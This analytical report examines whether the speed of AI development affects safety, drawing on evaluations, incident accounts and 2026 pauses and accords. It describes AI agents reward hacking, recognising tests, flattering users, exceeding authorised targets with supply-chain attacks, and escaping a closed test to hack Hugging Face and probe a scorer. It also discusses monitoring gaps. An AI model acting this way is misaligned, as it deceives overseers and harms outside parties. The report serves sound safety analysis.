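Most of these figures come from companies describing their own products. Gray Swan, a security startup, compared models from different developers in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (December 2026). In 25 scenarios that gave agents a chance to cheat, GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8 percent of runs. Fable 5.2 cheated in 4.1 percent, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 percent, Grok 4.7 in 50.9 percent and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 percent. Gray Swan also tests models in collaboration with OpenAI, so it is not entirely independent.

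The tracker's results are evidence against the simple claim that faster developers make less safe models. OpenAI released new versions every couple of months and still had the lowest rate of cheating on tasks. Models available at the same time also differed greatly, which suggests that a company's training methods matter a great deal at any given pace. But cheating is only one kind of misbehaviour, and developers have a commercial reason to fix it even in a race.

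Harm can also increase while the rate of misbehaviour falls. OpenAI's monitor flagged serious misbehaviour by GPT-6 Astra in about 1 in 1,600 simulated tasks, compared with 1 in 740 for GPT-5.6 Sol. If people give the newer model more than about twice as many tasks, the total number of incidents goes up. Each incident may also do more damage, because GPT-6 Astra is the first model that OpenAI rates as "Critical" for cyber capability, the level at which a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance.

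### Safer models, or better recognition of tests?

If a model behaves well only when it recognises a test, good scores are weak evidence of how it behaves in real use. Testers look for this by counting how often a model's written reasoning mentions that it may be in a test. Apollo found such remarks in 41.1 percent of GPT-6 Astra's samples, compared with 27.7 percent for GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning setting. The AI Security Institute found that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered the possibility in 96 percent of cases. These tests differ, so the percentages don't show a trend. Anthropic also found that Mythos 5.2 voiced this suspicion more often than the company's other recent models, and acknowledged that this makes the model's real behaviour harder to predict. The fall from 39 to 3.1 percent in the sandbox tests could therefore reflect either better behaviour or better recognition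 of tests.

OpenAI's replay of coding tasks provides some evidence on which explanation is right. The company took real conversations between its staff and earlier models, cut each off before the last turn, and had both GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra continue with simulated tools. Across 54,218 tasks, its monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 73 times for GPT-5.6 Sol and 34 times for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6 Astra's reasoning contained a remark about a test in 9.6 percent of tasks, compared with 2.8 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI excluded every task where it found such a remark from either model, GPT-6 Astra still had about 57 percent fewer serious flags.

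So openly expressed suspicion doesn't explain that improvement. Unwritten suspicion still could, and the study on reasoning without writing suggests that newer models have less need to write things down. But the simulation was fairly realistic. When another model had to pick the real conversation from a pair, it chose the simulated one 42.6 percent of the time, and random guessing would give 50 percent. On balance, the result is good evidence of a real improvement in ordinary coding work, although searches for credentials became more common. It is much weaker evidence about rare situations in which a model would have more to gain by misbehaving.

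A second disagreement concerns whether GPT-6 Astra stays within its instructions. In OpenAI's own test, modelled on a security incident earlier in the year, the rate of going beyond the authorised target fell from 48 percent to zero. By contrast, the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra attacked outside targets more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 did in a difficult hacking exercise where internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. It created fake identities and tried to slip malicious code into other people's software, all in simulation. Constantin's *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* (2026) gives the headline rate as 29.2 percent of simulations.

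Both results can be correct. A company that has just had an incident will work hard to prevent that particular failure, and its model may then do much better on a test modelled on the incident than on a test of something similar. On 9 September OpenAI revised its system card to explain how its test related to the model's training, and added that observing no failures does not establish reliability. Clear instructions also greatly reduced the attacks in the institute's exercise. In one comparison, attacks occurred in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out.

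Recognising a test can make a model look worse as well as better. In its reasoning, GPT-6 Astra often considered that the institute's exercise might be simulated, and it sometimes correctly identified mistakes in the simulation. If it attacked only because it had worked out that nobody could be hurt, the 29.2 percent figure overstates the danger. But in earlier incidents, models from other developers attacked real systems after wrongly describing them as simulated, so a model's belief that its target is simulated offers little reassurance.

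Undetected cheating adds to the uncertainty. The AI Security Institute treats its counts of cheating as minimum figures because its monitor may miss some cases. If newer models are better at hiding misbehaviour, measured rates could fall faster than true rates.

### The pace of law

Law has moved more slowly than capability or testing, at least in Europe. The EU's AI Act sets requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed those requirements to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The requirements for the first group were due to apply in August 2026, so they were delayed by 16 months. If METR's time horizons kept doubling every 131 days, they would grow about thirteenfold in that time.

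That comparison makes the delay look worse than it is. The postponed duties mostly concern how organisations use AI in sensitive areas, and the harm from a system that unfairly rejects job applicants doesn't grow thirteenfold because frontier models can do longer tasks. Lawmakers can also act quickly when a harm is obvious. The same amendment banned apps that create fake nude images of people, and that ban began to apply on 2 December, little more than four months after the amendment took effect (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, December 2026).

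### What experts think about racing

With so little direct evidence, researchers have also asked experts for their judgement. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and then revise their answers. It had 272 participants from 37 countries and ran for three rounds between September and November 2025. Each expert rated only the risks they knew about, dividing 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years. The top level, "catastrophic", meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or comparable damage to things like democracy.

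One of the 24 risks was "competitive dynamics", defined as a race in which developers or states build and deploy AI rapidly, making them more likely to release unsafe systems. Assuming organisations continued as they were, the experts rated its severity at an average of 3.49 out of 5, level with dangerous capabilities and with weapons and cyberattacks. They put the chance of catastrophic harm from it at 16.6 percent, with a 95 percent range from 12.0 to 21.6 percent. Assuming governments and companies made practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks, their average estimate fell to about 7 percent. That was one of the largest drops in the study, so the experts seem to have thought people could do something about racing.

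Most experts expected substantial harm from AI, but their estimates of how likely the catastrophic outcomes were varied widely around the averages. When all the participants chose the three risks that most concerned them, the most common choice was weapons and cyberattacks, which only 27 percent selected. Competitive dynamics was not among the top five.

Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may be more worried than other experts, and that specialists often give higher probabilities to extreme events than skilled forecasters do. Of the experts they invited directly or through colleagues, 20 percent took part. A very costly series of cyberattacks could also meet the survey's threshold for catastrophe, which is far less severe than the loss of human control in Gan's models. The 16.6 percent therefore does not estimate the risk in those models.

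The definition is a bigger problem for the question of speed, because it already includes the claim that racing makes unsafe releases more likely. The experts were therefore judging how much harm this would do, not whether it happens. A respondent who believed that competition mostly improves safety could express that only by giving a low severity rating. The study is good evidence that many specialists take racing seriously, but it provides no independent evidence on whether racing makes unsafe releases more likely.

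AI researchers in general were more divided. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace and colleagues asked people who had published at leading AI conferences what rate of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. Respondents were told to assume that any change in speed would affect all projects equally, so a slowdown would not favor less careful rivals. About 35 percent preferred slower progress, 27 percent the current speed and 38 percent faster progress. Yet about 70 percent wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority, so many of them must have thought that safety could improve without a slowdown. The survey took place in late 2023, before nearly all the developments described here, and opinions may have changed a good deal since.

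### Why trends can't isolate the effect of speed

These measurements don't show whether the speed of development makes AI more or less safe. Capability growth sped up after 2023, but the money invested in AI, the number of users and the amount of safety research all grew too. The apparent relationship between speed and safety also depends on which measure of safety is used. Between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.2, the use of outside credentials and files fell by 92 percent, which would suggest that fast development makes AI safer, but awareness of tests rose over roughly the same period, which would suggest the opposite.

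The way people measure safety also changed. OpenAI increased the number of categories of misbehaviour it tracks from 6 to 11, and a broader definition produces more flags even if a model behaves as before. OpenAI's comparison of GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-6 Astra avoids this problem by applying the same monitor to both models, but a chart that took each model's figures from its own system card would still have it.

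Causation may also run the other way, as it may have in the drug reviews. A company can release a model sooner if the model does well in safety tests, so fast releases would be correlated with good scores even if speed did not improve the scores.

Frontier AI also has no equivalent of the structural genomics groups, which Hill and Stein could use as a comparison because those groups had little to gain from being first. Every developer near the frontier faces rivals. Comparing generations of models doesn't help much either, because a later model is usually both more capable and developed faster, and either difference could change how safely it behaves.

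Researchers could still test directly whether short testing periods miss faults. A developer could give outside testers several weeks with a model and ask them to record their conclusions after three days and again at the end. Faults that appeared only in the second report would be ones that three days of testing missed. Repeating this with several models and different testers would show whether three days is usually enough. It would not measure how much the whole field would have learned about safety if the model had arrived a year later.

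## Incidents at AI companies: how much of the blame belongs to speed?

Until a developer runs such an experiment, the best evidence about missed faults comes from companies' own accounts of what went wrong in past incidents. Critics often blame these incidents on haste. This is easy to do because nearly every AI company is in a hurry, so almost any incident will show signs of haste, whether or not haste caused it.

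### A test for blaming speed

Four questions help to separate haste from other causes:

- Did the company skip or shorten a check that it already knew how to do?
- Did the people involved give lack of time, or a competitor, as the reason?
- Would the company have found the fault if it had waited longer?
- Did slower developers with equally capable models avoid the fault?

The most important question is what would have changed if the company had waited. A skipped check doesn't prove that speed was to blame, because the company may have wanted to save money or may not have thought of the check. Its staff may blame the schedule to excuse a mistake, or keep quiet about it to protect the company. Comparing the company with slower developers is fair only if their models are equally capable, since a model that can't break into a network won't do so no matter how quickly it was developed.

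The answer also depends on how the company would have used the extra time. A few days spent on a new test may reveal much more than another month of repeating the same tests. At Knight Capital, a second technician could have checked the eight servers quickly, without delaying the launch.

### The flattering update to GPT-4o

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, sycophantic. The model flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the company could see by Sunday 27 April that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day.

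The fault came from training. OpenAI scores a model's answers and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a score based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. The update also changed how the model used memory and gave it fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the influence of the main score, which had been limiting sycophancy.

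OpenAI put the update through its usual checks. The automated tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for a while and researchers were already studying related problems such as emotional reliance. OpenAI released the update because of the favourable results, despite the testers' impressions, and later called this the wrong decision.

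Nothing in this account suggests that OpenAI skipped a check or cut one short to meet a deadline. More testing of the same kind might have made the company more confident, because the users' approval was part of the problem. A delay would have helped only if OpenAI had used it to find out what was bothering the testers. That might not have taken long, since OpenAI was already adding sycophancy tests to its release process a week after the update.

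There is some evidence that OpenAI was in a hurry. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* quotes an OpenAI employee who, days before the company withdrew the update, boasted that it was the quickest yet to the main GPT-4o line and that releases were accelerating. A company that takes pride in its speed may be reluctant to delay a release over a vague feeling that something is wrong. But this is a guess about OpenAI's culture, and the company had an obvious interest in not describing itself as rushed.

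It is also unclear whether a slower developer would have done better. Two months earlier, Anthropic had checked the written reasoning of Claude 3.7 Sonnet for sycophancy and found it in only 0.01 percent of 9,833 conversations. That check did not cover the model's answers, where OpenAI's problem lay. Most of the blame for the GPT-4o update therefore belongs to the training scores and the missing test, though haste may be one reason OpenAI didn't investigate its testers' doubts.

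### The attack on Hugging Face

The most serious of these incidents involved a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. In July 2026, the company was testing several models' hacking skills in a closed system, using a set of 898 tasks called ExploitGym. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but they got around both restrictions, broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, and obtained a limited amount of private data. They also gained control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The research model drove most of the attack, and GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

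METR and Redwood Research, another research organisation, investigated separately and found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages without permission, 700 of which joined the attack (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). By the time they attacked Hugging Face, the agents could already produce an answer to any task without solving it properly. Their main aim was to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could make their answers look legitimate. The effort was pointless because OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how an agent had found its answer.

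In this case, OpenAI did leave out a check that it knew how to do. It already used software to look for misbehaviour in models' written reasoning during many training runs and most internal coding work, but not during these tests. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring it had in August would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. The monitoring available during the tests might have done worse, because by August OpenAI had used the incident to make its monitor better at spotting this kind of behaviour. The tests also lacked protections that customers' versions have. OpenAI later found that adding ChatGPT's usual software and instructions could make attacks on infrastructure more than 100 times rarer.

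OpenAI does not attribute these omissions to lack of time. It says it left out the safeguards it uses in its products because the tests were meant to measure what the models could do. That is a sensible reason to let a model attempt a hacking task, but not to leave out monitoring, since software that only reads the model's reasoning wouldn't have affected the measurement. Monitoring uses computing power, and OpenAI has since allocated significantly more to it, so the company may have been saving compute rather than time. However, compute saved on monitoring can be used to speed up capability research.

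Waiting alone had not helped. In late May, about six weeks before the attack, an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages and noticed that agents had reached the internet. The leaders who responded to a related security problem on 5 July did not know about the messages. Their teams blocked a route the agents had used, rebuilt the affected system and restarted the tests. By 8 July, the agents were exchanging messages again.

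A longer wait before that restart could well have prevented the attack, if OpenAI had used the time to find out what the agents had been doing. The quick restart is the clearest sign of haste in the case, but the leaders may have believed that they had fixed the problem. The outside investigation can't settle this because, according to Forlini, OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine only 7 to 13 July, which leaves out the warning in May and the first response on 5 July.

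Training also contributed. OpenAI found that a training run that helped produce the research model had reinforced attempts to cheat by probing the test system, and that these attempts had become more common during the run. The agents rarely gave up, even when a task appeared impossible. The 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages.

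The agents had enough time. Those most involved had an unusually large allowance for reasoning, and some turned to riskier methods as they used more of it. A longer test under the same conditions would therefore have been more dangerous. This is an example of state hazard, since each extra day with a capable model in a badly protected system was another chance for an attack.

ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta also disclosed hacks that their models had carried out on their own initiative. Those models had internet access, sometimes by accident, so only OpenAI's agents had escaped from a closed test. But Anthropic and Meta are in the same race, so they are poor examples of slow developers. OpenAI's models may also have escaped because they were better at hacking.

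The speed of the agents' decisions made the attack harder to stop. Once one agent had found a way to get data out of Hugging Face, hundreds were using it within hours. OpenAI discovered its agents' role on 20 July, about a week after the attack peaked. It now expects staff who receive a severe alert to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. But hundreds of agents can do a lot in 30 minutes, and OpenAI says it eventually wants to fully automate shutdowns for severe problems.

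One agent's behaviour resembles that seen in the experiments with deadlines. It hesitated to attack an outside company because the attack seemed unauthorised, but went ahead after another agent told it to and gave it six minutes. The apparent permission may have mattered more than the deadline, since the first agent called the message an "authorization" in its reasoning.

OpenAI's remarks about the pace of work are mostly about the future. The company wrote that safeguards must stay ahead of risks and that it would slow capability growth when necessary. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that developers might have to slow down to give society time to prepare for new capabilities, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. In these statements, neither the company nor Altman blamed the attack on haste.

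However, OpenAI paused some of its training afterwards to strengthen its security, and reported that the work took substantial engineering effort and delayed its research. If the missing protections required that much work, the company had let its models' capabilities advance faster than its security, and slower capability growth would have left more time to build those protections. This is a better reason to blame development speed than the quick restart in July, but it doesn't apply to the monitoring software, which already existed.

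### The warning before Claude 3.7 Sonnet

Time pressure is easier to see in a case where nothing went wrong. In mid-February 2025, days before Anthropic planned to release Claude 3.7 Sonnet, senior safety staff warned Amodei that the model might help people make biological weapons. Bloomberg Businessweek reported in May that competitors were rushing out their own models at the time and that Anthropic was completing a funding round that valued it at more than $60 billion.

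The staff offered to work through the night and finish the extra tests in 72 hours to keep the release on schedule. Amodei says he told them they wouldn't do a good job that way and should take longer. After almost a week, they concluded the model was less dangerous than they had feared. The news site Hvylya, summarising an investigation by *TIME*, puts the whole delay at ten days. Amodei called the delay "painful" because of the competition.

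Anthropic's published results show that the judgement was not straightforward. In its trials, people had 12 hours over two days to plan how to obtain a biological weapon. Some had only the internet, while others also had a version of the model without its safeguards.

| Participants | Average score without the model | Average score with the model |
|---|---|---|
| Recruited from outside | 24% | 50% |
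| Anthropic employees | 27% | 57% |

The model multiplied scores by about 2.1. Anthropic had decided beforehand that an average score of 80 percent would indicate dangerous ability, and its further analysis suggested that the risk would remain acceptable if scores rose to as much as 2.8 times the baseline. Every plan still contained a mistake that would have made it fail. But one employee scored 91 percent, and the model's score of 69.7 percent on a separate virology test neither ruled out the danger nor confirmed it. Anthropic released the model with its existing level of protection, but warned of a substantial probability that the next one would need more.

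In this case, the company faced explicit time pressure and resisted it. The extra days resolved a serious doubt, and there turned out to be no fault. A rushed test would probably have led to the same release, so the outcome doesn't show that the delay was necessary. The delay was still valuable because Amodei didn't know whether there was a fault when he made the decision.

Anthropic had also committed in advance, in its Responsible Scaling Policy, to stronger safeguards for any model that could significantly help someone with basic technical training make such a weapon. The staff who raised the alarm could point to that commitment, whereas OpenAI's testers had only a feeling that something was wrong with GPT-4o.

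The decision supports only limited conclusions. The account of the conversation comes from Amodei, who has an interest in appearing careful, and a company that accepts a delay of ten days might not accept one of six months.

Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a known fault that it had only partly fixed. The model sometimes cheated on programming tests by writing code that returned the expected answers, usually after several attempts at a real solution had failed. More time might have allowed a fuller fix, but the problem is stubborn. It is a form of reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in a way its developers didn't intend. Reward hacking also led to the attack on Hugging Face 17 months later.

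### The case for learning by early release

Many developers believe that some faults appear only when large numbers of people use a model. OpenAI drew this lesson from the GPT-4o update. It noted that people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than a year earlier, the kind of unexpected use that testers can't easily prepare for.

Testers may miss rare faults because they see too few conversations. If a fault occurs in one conversation in 100,000, testers who hold 10,000 conversations have only about a 10 percent chance of seeing it. Ten million conversations with the public would contain about 100 examples.

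One argument for releasing models early is that weak models can do only limited harm, so developers should release them and learn to find and fix their faults before more powerful models arrive. If developers hold their models back, the public will first encounter AI when it is already very capable, and any surprises will be more damaging. The GPT-4o update fits this argument well, since two days of ordinary use revealed what OpenAI's tests had missed.

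But companies can also find faults by methods other than public use, and these sometimes work better. Anthropic's automated monitoring found, in records of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's training, that the model cheated on programming tests. User testing missed the cheating because it was rare and mostly followed repeated failures.

Learning about a fault also does little good unless developers act on it. By 2026 they had known about reward hacking for about a decade, and experience with Claude 3.7 Sonnet had shown that repeated failure could trigger it. OpenAI still gave its agents tasks that might have had no solution, and had not trained them well enough to stop safely when they got stuck. The lesson from weaker models did apply to a stronger one, as Li Gan assumes in his model of the takeoff period. But he also assumes that knowledge gives protection, and OpenAI lacked that protection despite having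 much of the relevant knowledge.

The argument for early release fails once a single fault can do great harm. OpenAI could withdraw the GPT-4o update, but withdrawing a model would not undo a biological weapon it had already helped someone make. Learning from a fault can prevent later harm, but if the first fault is catastrophic, the harm prevented may be far smaller than the damage done, and after human extinction nobody would be left to learn. According to Hvylya, Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, compared the company's work to driving down a cliff road where a mistake is fatal, now at 75 instead of 25.

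Developers therefore need to know when a model has become too dangerous to learn about through early release, and the mixed results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet show how hard that can be to judge. Early release also can't reveal the faults of a model that a company uses only internally, like the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

Even where the argument works, it supports early release rather than fast development. A company could release a fairly harmless model as soon as it was ready and then take longer over the next one, giving users more time to find faults at each level of capability. It could also release a model to a limited group first, as OpenAI planned to do with an optional "alpha" phase. That would limit the harm, but the small group who tried the GPT-4o update liked it, so a limited release helps only if the company looks for the right problems.

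### Incidents that nobody hears about

These three cases can't show how often haste causes failures, because they are not a random sample of releases. Suppose that 80 of 100 releases are rushed, and that 5 percent of rushed and unrushed releases alike fail. Four of the five failures will then be rushed releases. Someone who studied only the failures might conclude that haste was the main cause, although it made no difference. To avoid that mistake, researchers also need to know how many rushed releases turned out well.

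Few people investigate uneventful releases. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in the model's first year, and some that caused no scandal may have been just as hurried as the one it withdrew.

Avoided failures are also hard to count. The public knows about the delay to Claude 3.7 Sonnet because Anthropic's leaders described it to journalists. Other companies may have delayed a model without telling anyone, or had staff work through the night on rushed tests that found nothing wrong. When such cases go uncounted, careful work looks rarer and haste looks more dangerous than they really are.

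Some failures also go unreported, which could make rushing look safer than it is. OpenAI learned that its agents had attacked Hugging Face only after Hugging Face disclosed a break-in. A company with weaker monitoring, or a victim that didn't notice the break-in, might never have reported it. Companies also decide how much to publish about an incident.

A law that required companies to report incidents would help only if it covered enough incidents. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in July 2026, would require companies to report a short list of events, including ten or more deaths, $100 million in damage and loss of control over a model. But *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* points out that the requirement would apply only to events that occurred outside structured testing. The attack on Hugging Face began during a structured test, so a developer might argue that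 it didn't have to report such an attack. The list probably wouldn't have covered the GPT-4o update either.

A more useful record would cover every frontier release and include how long the model was tested, any warnings from staff, any delay, and any faults found later. Researchers could then compare rushed releases with unhurried ones. They would still have to account for the problem that complicated the drug studies, because companies may spend the longest testing the models that worry them most.

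## Attempts to slow down in 2026: what companies and governments did

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both deliberately delayed training and announced it. Their leaders also asked governments for limits that would bind everyone. The year therefore provides some evidence about whether developers can slow down and what they gain by it. That evidence is limited because the companies decided when to slow down and for how long, and wrote most of the accounts themselves.

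### From the 2023 letter to the employees' statement

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on extreme risks, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. No leading developer did so. Elon Musk signed the letter and announced his own AI company, xAI, a few months later.

By 2026 some developers were making similar requests. On 4 June, Anthropic proposed a worldwide agreement to temporarily pause, or at least slow, the development of new frontier models, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic calls for global pause in AI development before humans lose control* (2026). Its reason was that AI systems might soon be able to improve themselves without human oversight.

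In July, 1,171 employees of AI companies signed a more modest statement, *Pacing the Frontier*. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing automated AI research, so that people would have the option to slow that research later. *Pacing the Frontier* did not ask anyone to slow down, so people could sign it without agreeing that the time to do so had come. This helps to explain why its signatories included people as senior as Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer.

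Some signatories wanted more. John Schulman, chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, said laboratories should start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that companies had to coordinate because none would stop alone.

### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI slowed down that same month, after its agents attacked Hugging Face. It first stopped all research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access, then checked each kind of work before letting it resume. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, reports that the company also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores. OpenAI's largest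 planned run of this kind was still on hold on 18 August, while smaller runs and tests continued.

The company used the time mainly for security. It tightened the isolation of programs written by its models, cut risky work off from the internet, and removed shared services that an agent might exploit. It also extended its monitoring to all reinforcement learning and testing in which models as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol used tools. It moved safety research to the more secure systems first so that it could restart before other work.

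Some of these changes will slow OpenAI down long after the pause. The company estimates that monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the work it monitors. With a fixed number of chips, that leaves about 17 percent less computing power for the work itself. If research speed rises with the square root of compute, as Gan assumes, research that needs this monitoring runs about 9 percent slower and loses roughly a month of progress over a year. A permanent safety requirement can therefore delay a developer more than a two-week pause that attracts much more attention.

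OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 16 days after reporting that a significant amount of work on Astra was still paused. Later that month it paused again. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* reports that OpenAI stopped training its latest models hours after disclosing that, over the summer, its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching federal websites. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, attributes the pause to an internal model that got around security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet. Both incidents may have contributed.

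OpenAI said it would resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards, and that it expected to pause again in future. The September pause lasted 11 days. It applied to training, and the company's commercial plans went ahead. On 29 September, at its annual developer conference, OpenAI announced many products, including a new personal assistant designed to work more independently.

### The essay of 12 September

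Between OpenAI's two pauses, Amodei (2026) called on the whole industry in *We Must Pace the Frontier* to improve its models more slowly. He gave two reasons. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. Second, the attack on Hugging Face had convinced him that a group of agents that was more capable but behaved no better could do catastrophic damage. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a group might be able to take over much of the internet.

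He proposed three steps:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators the same kind of access as its employees, so that they can check whether it keeps its promises.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government support.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, especially China.

Anthropic committed itself to the first step immediately. The other two depend on other people.

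The heads of rival companies responded within hours. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reports that Musk wrote "Dario is right", Altman agreed on the need to pace frontier AI development, and Google DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis called the direction correct but said the details needed work. None of them gave a number, and Berkowitz noted that the companies had yet to agree on what "slow" meant.

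### The White House Accord

On 29 September the heads or senior executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip company Nvidia met President Trump and signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for all AI.) Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists its four layers of control:

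- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and behaviour during training and use
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them and makes sure the company fixes any problems

The Accord sets no limit on the speed of AI development and no penalty for violating its terms. It allows that laws might eventually make sense, but creates no new legal requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. On the same day, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). This weakens the case for self-policing, although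 an independent auditor might have made such warnings harder to ignore.

People judged the voluntary approach by what they wanted from it. Sacks, an AI adviser to Trump, treated the Accord as proof that companies were accepting responsibility, whereas Amodei called it only "a start". In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Londono (2026) welcomed a voluntary commitment as a step towards self-regulation but thought it left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

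Gan's model predicts that the Accord will not slow the race. The Accord may also do little to build trust between rivals, because the auditors report to the company's own board and competitors need not learn what they find. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, pacing depends on each firm noticing quickly when the other speeds up. Amodei's embedded evaluators would help firms notice this better than the Accord's auditors would, if the evaluators could publish whether a company was keeping to its limits.

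### What Anthropic delayed in November

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) outlined a possible law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* and announced that Anthropic would begin to follow the law's principles voluntarily. Two of the company's measures directly affect speed.

Anthropic postponed pretraining of its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long initial stage in which a model learns from an enormous amount of data. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety by January. Amodei said no particular incident had prompted the decision. The company wanted time to improve its models' alignment and to protect their weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy. Anthropic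 also moved more than 100 technical staff from advancing its models to safety projects, according to Rojas (2026) in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*.

The second measure concerns recursive self-improvement. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable. Amodei wants a law requiring a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, which a government agency could extend. He describes the 14-day wait as an experiment and a small first step.

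| Measure | What it delays | What continues |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July and August | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release, for two weeks, and the largest planned run for longer | Smaller training runs and tests |
| OpenAI, September | Training of its latest models, for 11 days | Product launches |
| Anthropic, pretraining | The first stage of training its next frontier model, for at least six weeks | Sales of current models and smaller research projects |
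| Anthropic, waiting period | Use of each new frontier model in capability research, for 14 days | The same research with older models |
| Amodei's proposed law | Use of each new frontier model in capability research, for 60 to 90 days at first | The same research with older models |

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Delays Pretraining for Next Frontier Model Until January* (2026) points out that the pretraining delay does not cover all of Anthropic's research and development. The company can still improve models that have already finished pretraining, and it may recover some of the lost time. If its computing power doubles every six months, as Gan assumes for the industry, the company will have about 17 percent more by the end of the six-week delay. A run that would have taken 90 days could then take 77, and would finish about four weeks late instead of six.

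The waiting period costs less time than its length suggests, because researchers can keep working with the previous model. Suppose the new model would make them twice as fast. In 14 days with the old model, they do work that would have taken 7 days with the new one, so they lose only 7 days. In general,

time lost = waiting period × (1 − 1/s)

where s is how many times faster research goes with the new model than with the old one.

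| Waiting period | Time lost if the new model makes research 1.25 times as fast | Time lost if it makes research twice as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 3 days | 7 days |
| 60 days | 12 days | 30 days |
| 90 days | 18 days | 45 days |

The rule therefore has the most effect when a new model is a big improvement, which is also when people most need time to study it. But in Gan's model, a permanent restriction to older models raised the risk under some assumptions. Anthropic might also lose no time if it would have spent the first two weeks testing the model anyway. In that case, its promise would mainly prevent it from skipping the tests in a hurry. METR needs one to two weeks to estimate a model's time horizon, so 14 days is enough for a basic outside measurement but probably not for a thorough investigation of the model's behaviour.

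### Was there nothing to study in 2023?

Amodei opposed a pause in 2023 and still thinks it would have made little sense then. He argues that the value of a pause depends on what people do with it. The models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or carry out serious deception or cyberattacks, so he compares studying their alignment to learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria. Current models can do these things, and he calls them an almost endless "gold mine" of insight into what can go wrong. He believes an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used it well.

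Gan and the AI Futures Project have the same disagreement over when to pause. Amodei's position is reasonable if research on weak models mostly fails to apply to strong ones. The attack on Hugging Face gives some support for this, since hundreds of agents cooperated in a way no 2023 model could have.

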